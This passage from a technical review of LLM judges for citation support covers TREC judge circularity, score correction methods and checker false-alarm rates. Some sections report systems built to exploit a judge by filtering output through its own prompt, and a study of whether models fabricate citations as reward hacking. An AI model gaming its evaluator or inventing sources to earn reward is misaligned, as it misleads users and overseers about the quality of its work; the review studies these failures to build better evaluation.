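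They had also entered a submission designed to exploit a model judge. It collected the top results from 15 preliminary rankings and used GPT-4o to order them. The submission ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors' labels.

Finally, Clarke and Dietz simulated what would have happened if every team had used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results before submitting them:

| Tau between UMBRELA and the assessors | Original submissions | After reordering |
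|---|---|---|
| Top 60 systems | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 5 systems | not reported | −0.40 |

The most convincing evidence in the simulation is the inflation of the scores. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'. The changes in tau are harder to interpret. Reordering every system's results by the same labels makes the systems more alike, and so harder for any judge to rank. The tau of −0.40 comes from only ten pairs of systems, seven of them in opposite orders, and most of the disagreement among the top 20 was there before the reordering. The simulation is also a worst case, because the same labels were used both to reorder the results and to grade them.

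Reordering also consistently improved the results when scored with the assessors' labels. UMBRELA is therefore a useful part of a search engine, but a system that includes it needs to be evaluated by a different judge. Both sides can be right about their data, because Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA on submissions that mostly didn't use a judge like it. A high tau on those submissions is weak evidence of how UMBRELA will rank later systems that do.

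*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already considered two replies to the circularity objection: the judge might be too expensive to run inside a search engine, or it might have information that the search engine lacks. The paper concedes that a search engine could afford to use the judge just to reorder a few results. Cost would be even less of an obstacle for citations, since a system needs to check only the few sentences it is about to publish.

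Later evidence also suggests that a judge can give the right label for the wrong reason. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to highlight every relevant passage in Wikipedia articles that people had already marked up in the same way. The models often highlighted different text than people had, especially when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Some models called too many articles relevant, while larger and newer ones were too strict. Saha and colleagues conclude that models can reduce human assessors' work but not replace them.

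### Filtering answers with the judge's own prompt

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the test to reports with citations. They built a system called Crucible and graded it with Auto-ARGUE, a judge that checks each sentence for nuggets and for support from its citations. Both used Llama 3.3 70B. NIST assessors had written the nuggets for the test's 19 report requests without help from a model.

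Crucible drafts its own nuggets, then extracts sentences from the retrieved documents to cover them and cites the document each sentence came from. One version also ran every candidate sentence through Auto-ARGUE's own support prompt and discarded those that failed. This raised the citation support score by 18% to 20% in relative terms.

In another version, they gave Crucible the assessors' nuggets, as if it had predicted them all. With the filters added, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget recall, citation support and two other measures. No real system would predict every nugget, but one could predict many if a model had drafted the official list, as GPT-4o did for much of TREC 2024. The system and the evaluator could then produce similar lists without any leak.

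Dietz and colleagues also entered several versions in TREC 2025. In RAGTIME, a report-writing track scored by Auto-ARGUE, filtering raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. The judge's scores barely differed between their approaches, and when nearly every score is 0.99, the scores can't be used to choose between versions. In the RAG Track, where people labelled the citations, weighted precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across the group's methods. The tracks had different questions and scoring rules, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure how much the judge inflated the scores.

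The citation filter may still improve the reports. When the group compared two reports on one topic, its members disagreed about which had more relevant facts, but one found the citations in the filtered report more trustworthy. Dietz and colleagues recommend that future systems adopt the filter. Developers who do so would need people, or a judge with different weaknesses, to measure how much it helped.

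Auto-ARGUE is a fairly good judge by current standards. In the contest that Tran and colleagues entered, which used RAGTIME data and a human ranking of the systems, it had the highest tau, 0.64, but still put nearly one in five pairs of systems in the wrong order. The best of the contestants' judges reached 0.56 with a small entailment model that checked each sentence against only its first available source. Any developer could run a similar check on every draft.

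### Testing judges before the human labels exist

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a TREC project for comparing judges under conditions that make some of these problems easier to detect. Other TREC tracks supply new questions and participating systems' answers. The judges grade those answers before the human assessors do, so no judge can have been trained on the human labels. The organisers also delay publishing the labels and give developers only a measure of how well their judge agreed with those labels.

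Developers can submit a judge as a complete program. The organisers can then rerun it later on new or altered answers, or plant text in the source documents to see whether it sways the judge. Dietz and colleagues have contributed the modified versions of Crucible, so the project can test whether a judge still agrees with people when it rates systems built around a judge's method.

The first results come from a pilot with TREC 2025 data and simple judges. On the RAG Track, UMBRELA's prompt had a tau of 0.49 with the official ranking when run on a Llama model and 0.51 on a Qwen model. On DRAGUN, a track about helping readers judge the credibility of news articles, a program that mostly counts matching words reached 0.53, while the two model judges reached 0.40 and 0.43. But the program did worse than the model judges on a version of tau that gives more weight to the best systems.

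The pilot is partly circular because on the RAGTIME track it compares judges with another judge. That track's official scores came from Auto-ARGUE, which ran on a Llama model. The Llama version of UMBRELA agreed with those scores better than the Qwen version did, although the Qwen version did better on the other two tracks. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the shared model family, which is plausible, but the differences are small.

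Reusing Auto-ARGUE's support prompt with a slightly older Llama model and a different way of combining the labels produced a ranking that had a tau of only 0.47 with the official ranking for support. Knowing a judge's prompt may therefore not be enough to predict its scores, and a choice few readers would notice, such as the model's version number, can change which system wins.

### The judge as a reward

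In reinforcement learning, selection by score becomes part of training. With a citation judge, each round works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same query, usually with a search tool.
2. The judge gives each answer a support score, which serves as its reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

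In a simple version, the size of the adjustment depends on how far an answer's reward $r_i$ is from the average for that query:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Suppose four answers contain ten cited claims each and receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so $A$ is +0.2 for the first answer and −0.2 for the last. If the judge wrongly accepted two of the first answer's claims, only seven of its ten claims are supported, which matches the average reward, but the algorithm will still make the model more likely to write similar answers.

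Judge errors that fall randomly on good and bad answers mostly slow training down, but an error that follows a pattern pushes the model in the same direction every time. Answers that trigger the error can be rare at first and barely affect the judge's measured accuracy, but they become common once the model learns that they score well. So a judge's error rates on ordinary answers are a poor guide to its error rates on the answers that training will produce.

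The type of error a judge makes also affects what the model learns. Used as a reward, a lenient judge such as GPT-5.4-mini in the eight-judge benchmark would reward more unsupported claims. A strict one such as GPT-OSS-120B might train a model to copy its sources' wording, or to cite sources only for the most obvious facts. The reward formula matters too, since rewarding citation precision alone favours a short answer with one safe citation.

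A system can improve under a weak judge while getting worse under a stronger one. The best-known evidence comes from a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which didn't involve citations. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The large model's score rose higher before falling when the imitator was larger.

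A developer can watch for the same divergence by regularly scoring the answers with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. This works only if the second judge doesn't share the first one's errors. At TREC 2024, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o on disputed support labels much more than with the assessors, so it could easily have approved the same mistakes.

### Fabricated citations

A reward that counts citations without checking them could teach a model to invent citations. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs that this has happened in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any models.

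The study used 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open-weight models answered the questions without a search tool. They came from three families, each with a base model, trained mainly to predict text, and a model from each of three later training stages. A fabrication here is a citation to a work that doesn't exist, which is a cruder failure than citing a real page that doesn't support the claim.

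If models invent citations only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly on rarely cited works and on works that don't exist. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards the appearance of sources, fabrication would rise most steeply on rarely cited works, but it did not. The estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% at the final training stage on those works, but it also rose steeply on well-known works. The prediction failed again when three more models were added.

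The clearest result came from changing the prompt. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models after further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the share for the further-trained models to only about 45%, so length doesn't explain the effect. The base models' low figures are less impressive than they look, because those models rarely cited anything. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models added later, cited often and also fabricated more when asked for citations.

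Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked, with no information about whether the works existed. It preferred the final-stage answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A reward like this would favour answers with more citations rather than more convincing ones. A reward model trained on Search Arena's votes could learn the same preference, because voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

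The study concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause of the rise. The models may have just followed the instruction to cite something. Most of the rise had also already appeared by the end of the first stage of further training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward, which is evidence against the reward being the main cause. Settling the question would require training the same model with different rewards, such as one that checks whether cited works exist and one that doesn't.

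The exact percentages depend on an imperfect checker. It first looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases. This step alone matched human labels on only 46% of 50 citations, partly because the databases can lack real works. A model judge with web search then re-examined the citations that the lookup hadn't confirmed, which raised the match to 96%. But calling every citation real would have scored 88% on this sample. On a harder sample of 150 citations, the full procedure scored 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. Naboulsi assigned all the human labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

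The judge also became harsher partway through the work. The share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of questions, models and prompts had hardly changed. Three of four statistical tests showed no detectable difference in the size of this shift between prompts or training stages. The differences between prompts and stages are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

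## Testing a judge and correcting its scores

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its average score, though not its verdicts on single claims. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of claims from each system, with enough unsupported ones among them.
2. Have at least two people label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name, then settle their disagreements.
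3. Compare these gold labels with the verdicts to get the judge's false pass rate and false fail rate for each system.
4. Use the two rates to correct each system's score.
5. Report the corrected score with an interval that reflects the number of human labels as well as the number of claims the judge graded.

### Drawing the sample

Nobody knows which claims are unsupported until someone has labelled them, and a random sample of 100 claims from a good system may contain only ten. Evaluators therefore often label similar numbers of claims that the judge accepted and rejected. This turns up more unsupported claims, but it distorts the error rates unless the evaluator weights the labels afterwards. Suppose the truth about 1,000 claims is this:

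| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 796 | 16 | 812 |
| **Unsupported** | 94 | 94 | 188 |
| **Total** | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The false pass rate is 94/188, or 50%. If an evaluator labels all 110 rejected claims and 110 of the accepted ones, they will find 94 unsupported claims among the rejected and about 12 among the accepted. Without weighting, the false pass rate would be 12/106, or 11%. But each labelled accepted claim represents about eight accepted claims, so the 12 represent about 97, and the weighted estimate is 97/191, or 51%.

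Raters should not see the judge's verdicts, because people tend to agree with a label they can see, as the TREC assessors did with GPT-4o's labels. Raters should also get the full cited page, not just the passage the judge used, so that they can find evidence the judge missed.

### Correcting the score

The judge passes two groups of claims: the supported ones that it doesn't wrongly reject and the unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts. If $s$ is the true support rate, $a$ the false pass rate and $b$ the false fail rate, the observed pass rate $p$ is

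$$p = s(1 - b) + (1 - s)\,a$$

Solving for $s$ gives the correction:

$$s = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. For the judge in the table, with an observed pass rate of 89%, a false pass rate of 50% and a false fail rate of 2%, it gives

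$$s = \frac{0.89 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50 - 0.02} = \frac{0.39}{0.48} \approx 0.81$$

So about 19% of the claims are unsupported, not the 11% that the judge reported.

The standard error depends on the number of claims the judge graded ($n$) and on the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people labelled ($m_u$ and $m_s$):

$$SE = \frac{1}{1 - a - b}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-s)^2\,a(1-a)}{m_u} + \frac{s^2\,b(1-b)}{m_s}}$$

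A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples. With 100 human labels of each kind and a practically unlimited number of judge verdicts, the interval here runs from about 75% to 87%. With 25 of each, it runs from 69% to 93%. Running the judge on more claims wouldn't narrow either interval.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels each for supported and unsupported claims, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In this example, the best split of 200 labels is about 110 supported claims and 90 unsupported ones, because even a small error in the false fail rate affects four fifths of the claims.

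The formula also treats claims as independent, although misreading one page can affect several claims in the same answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, handled a similar problem by resampling its 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times. Each time, it drew new error rates and recalculated the corrected figure. An evaluator of search answers could resample whole answers in the same way.

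Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, applied the correction to AI Overviews on health questions. Their judge was HallOumi, a small open model from Oumi, and it accepted 47.1% of 12,175 cited statements. On 100 statements with human labels, it had rejected 16 of the 67 supported ones and accepted 3 of the 33 unsupported ones. The corrected support rate is therefore

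$$\frac{0.471 - 0.091}{1 - 0.091 - 0.239} \approx 0.567$$

The interval around the raw score was 46.1% to 48.2%, but it does not account for the judge's mistakes. The interval around the corrected score was 45.3% to 68.6%. Even that is probably too narrow, because only one person labelled each statement, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

### When the correction fails

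If the two error rates add up to 100%, the judge accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 100%, small mistakes in the error rates produce large mistakes in the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) advises reporting the denominator, Youden's J, and distrusting corrected scores when J is low. J is 0.48 for the invented judge and 0.67 for HallOumi.

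*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes an extreme case in which the judge reported no problems in a batch. No correction can recover the true rate from such a result without new human labels. The study also warns against applying error rates measured on one unit to another. For instance, error rates for whole sentences shouldn't be used to correct a score for the smaller claims inside them.

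Correcting one system's score with the judge's error rates on another can make a comparison worse than no correction at all. In the earlier example, the judge scored system A at 80% and system B at 84.5%, although their real support rates were 80% and 70%. If the evaluator measures the judge's errors only on A and uses them to correct both scores, A stays at 80% but B rises to 86%. With the judge's error rates on B, the formula gives B's real rate of 70%.

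Fiedler found the same failure in real data, using the judge Mistral Large to mark two models' exam answers as right or wrong. In mathematics, the judge's J was 0.40 for one model's answers and 0.52 for the other's. In biology, J was 0.09 and 0.38, and correcting the scores with shared error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. An evaluator therefore needs human labels for every system in a comparison, at least until there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are similar across systems.

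### Combining human and judge labels

The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It leaves out how many of the labelled claims were supported, which can waste a lot of information. In the invented case, 200 human labels on randomly chosen claims would give the support rate to within about 5.4 points without any judge. The correction formula, with 100 labels of each kind, gives it only to within about 6 points.

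Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sources. Let $J$ be 1 when the judge accepts a claim and $H$ be 1 when people find it supported. With $N$ claims that only the judge has graded and $n$ that people have labelled too:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j)$$

The first term is the judge's ordinary score. The second is the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the same claims. In the invented example, the judge's score is 89% and its verdicts average about 8 points too high, so the estimate is again 81%, but human labels on 200 randomly chosen claims narrow the margin of error to about 4.5 points.

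A 2024 refinement called PPI++ also decides how far to rely on the judge:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{H}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_N - \bar{J}_n)$$

Here $\bar{H}_n$ and $\bar{J}_n$ are the average human and judge labels on the human-labelled sample, and $\bar{J}_N$ is the judge's average on the rest. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves out the judge's labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The evaluator picks the value that makes the estimate most precise. In the invented case, this reduces the margin to 4.3 points, about the same as 310 human labels would give without the judge. Because the judge is poor, it saves about 110 labels, however many claims it grades.

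ARES, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues published in 2024, applied the method to systems that answer from retrieved documents. It trains small judges on synthetic examples to assess whether the retrieved passages are relevant and whether the answer is faithful to them and addresses the question. It then uses a small set of human labels and prediction-powered inference to put confidence intervals around the scores. Leung and colleagues point out that ARES grades each answer as a whole, so it doesn't show which citation failed.

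Interest has grown quickly since then. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that combine judge and human labels in this way. It also extends the method to leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose which two models people compare next. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to rankings. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on only 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. The study therefore trained a classifier to predict which comparisons they would agree on, and so where the judge was worth using.

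The counts that Agnoli and colleagues published are enough to try each method on their health statements:

| Method | Support rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 47.1% | 46% to 48% |
| Correction formula | 56.7% | 45% to 69% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 52% to 68% |
| PPI++ ($\lambda$ about 0.6) | 63% | 56% to 70% |
| 100 human labels alone | 67% | 58% to 76% |

The last three rows assume that the 100 statements were a random sample, which the paper doesn't establish. HallOumi accepted 54% of them but 47.1% of all statements, so the sample may have been slightly easier. The methods differ in how they adjust for that. The four estimates that use human labels are compatible with one another, but three of their intervals lie well above the judge's score.

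Prediction-powered inference depends on that assumption more than the correction formula does. If the evaluator in the invented case picks 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims and forgets to weight them, prediction-powered inference gives a support rate of 65% instead of 81%. The correction formula still gives 81% because it needs only the judge's error rates, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But the formula is just as prone to error if the labelled claims are easier to judge than the others.

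### One in nine claims

Xu and colleagues reported that nearly one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support from the cited pages. The figure is the share of 98,020 claims that their judge, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, rejected. To test the judge, two annotators relabelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels:

| Judge's label | Meaning | Share of all claims | Verdicts confirmed |
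|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pages support the claim directly | 84.6% | 19 of 20 |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% | 19 of 20 |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% | 20 of 20 |

The first two labels count as supported. The annotators confirmed 98 of the 100 verdicts and agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.94), but the sample did not reflect the overall mix of verdicts. Sixty of the 100 came from the 11% of claims that the judge rejected, and only 20 came from the label that covers 85% of all claims.

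The judge was too generous in both errors. The paper doesn't report the correct labels, and the estimated unsupported rate depends heavily on them. If both claims were unsupported, weighting the errors by each label's share raises the unsupported rate from 11% to about 15.5%. The judge would then have a false pass rate of about 29%, despite its 98% agreement. If the "clear" claim was only vague, the annotators found no unsupported claims among the 20 clear ones, but up to 17% of all claims judged clear could still be unsupported. The true unsupported rate could then be as high as one in four.

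The perfect result for "omitted" is also less reassuring than it looks. The annotators checked each verdict against the pages the judge had matched to the claim, but the judge was told to list no pages for an omitted claim. The paper doesn't explain what the annotators read instead. Unless they searched all the cited pages, they could hardly have found support the judge had missed.

Some of the rejected claims may well have had support. The study had no access to the content of social media posts or videos, and about 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from Overviews that cited at least one. If those sources supported every such claim, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%. The judge accepted only 48% of claims in the climate category because weather pages had often changed by the time the crawler reached them.

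Other choices lowered the figure. One claim labelled "vague" gave a scheduled end time for the 2026 Oscars that the source listed for the 2025 ceremony. Many readers would call that claim unsupported, and counting all vague claims as unsupported raises the figure to 15.4%. The software that split the Overviews into claims also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100, so the judge did not assess them.

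The study is good evidence that AI Overviews on trending searches contain more than a few unsupported claims. It can't narrow the rate much further than 5% to 25%, and its "one in nine" shouldn't be compared with figures from other judges. On health, for example, Xu and colleagues' judge accepted 94.8% of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues' corrected estimate is 56.7%. Xu and colleagues used 74 Overviews on trending searches and accepted support from any page cited in the Overview. Agnoli and colleagues used thousands of Overviews on questions averaging 44 words and counted only the pages attached to the statement.

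### Panels, gold labels and planted errors

Human labels on a system's own answers are expensive, and evaluators have tried several ways to reduce the number they need. One is to use a panel of model judges, whose disagreements can help an evaluator decide which claims people should check. Leung and colleagues used six models to draft their gold labels. The models were unanimous on 870 of 1,248 decisions, and the human reviewer upheld those. When the models split, a single model dissented in 44% of cases, and the panel divided evenly in only 12%. Checking only the splits would miss any mistakes that all six models share.

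Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, argue that a vote also lacks any fixed standard, because it only averages the members' different thresholds. They tested five judges on 208 scientific claims with human labels:

| Judge | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 8% | 50% |
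| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 75% |

Four of the five judges are strict, so a majority vote would probably be strict too, but replacing two members could make it lenient. On one set of AI-written answers, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18% depending on the judge. When one judge flagged citations as unsupported, another accepted 60% to 80% of them.

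Goo and colleagues propose basing everything on gold labels. This is right in principle, but their own figures show that labels from one collection may be useless for another. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly rejected 75% of the supported claims in the test, yet it rejected at most 18% of all citations in the AI-written answers. The error rates from the test can't apply to these answers, because the model would then have rejected at least 75% of the citations, however many were good. Using those rates in the correction formula gives an impossible support rate of more than 300%.

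They ran into the same problem with a method for flagging doubtful citations. The judge gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support it, and gold labels determine the score below which a person should check. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, the evaluator takes the scores of $n$ citations known to be unsupported, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position

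$$k = \lceil 0.9\,(n + 1) \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 99 such citations, that is the 90th score. The guarantee holds on average if new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set their threshold with easy examples, which paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper, and it caught 90% of other examples of that kind. On unsupported claims that people had labelled, where the source was on the right topic, it caught 37%.

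Planted errors have a similar limitation. Testing a judge on supported claims and altered versions of them, as Chen and colleagues did, takes little work and shows which changes the judge misses. It doesn't show how often the judge will miss errors in real answers, because that depends on which errors the system makes. The false pass rate in the correction formula should therefore be measured on the system's own mistakes, with planted errors as a separate check for kinds of error the judge misses.

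### When a warning is worth checking

A judge can also flag individual citations for a person to check, and then its average score matters less than the number of false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies this for tools that check whether the references in scientific papers exist and have the right details. This task differs from judging support, but the arithmetic is the same. The test has 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, such as invented titles and swapped authors.

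The share of valid references that a tool wrongly flagged ranged from 4% to 70%. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of faulty references. Out of 1,000 references, 20 would then be faulty, and the published rates give these results:

| Tool | Faulty references caught | Valid references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
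| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |

A conference with little time for checking might choose Gemini, even though it misses half of the faulty references. A conference that can check 176 flags for every 1,000 references would do better with Claude. DeepSeek is hard to justify in either case. Flags for unsupported claims should be right more often, because unsupported claims are more common than faulty references. If 11% of claims were unsupported and Claude made errors at the same rates, about four in ten of its flags would be right.

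GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references when it had access to databases, but it tended to flag any reference missing from just one database, and every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues did much better by running a rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this method caught 99% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid ones. They built the program alongside the test, so they treat these results as the best case.

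The error rates also changed over time. Between May and September 2026, the share of valid references that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, although the model's name stayed the same. An evaluator who corrects a judge's autumn scores using error rates measured in spring could therefore be relying on outdated rates. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 points.
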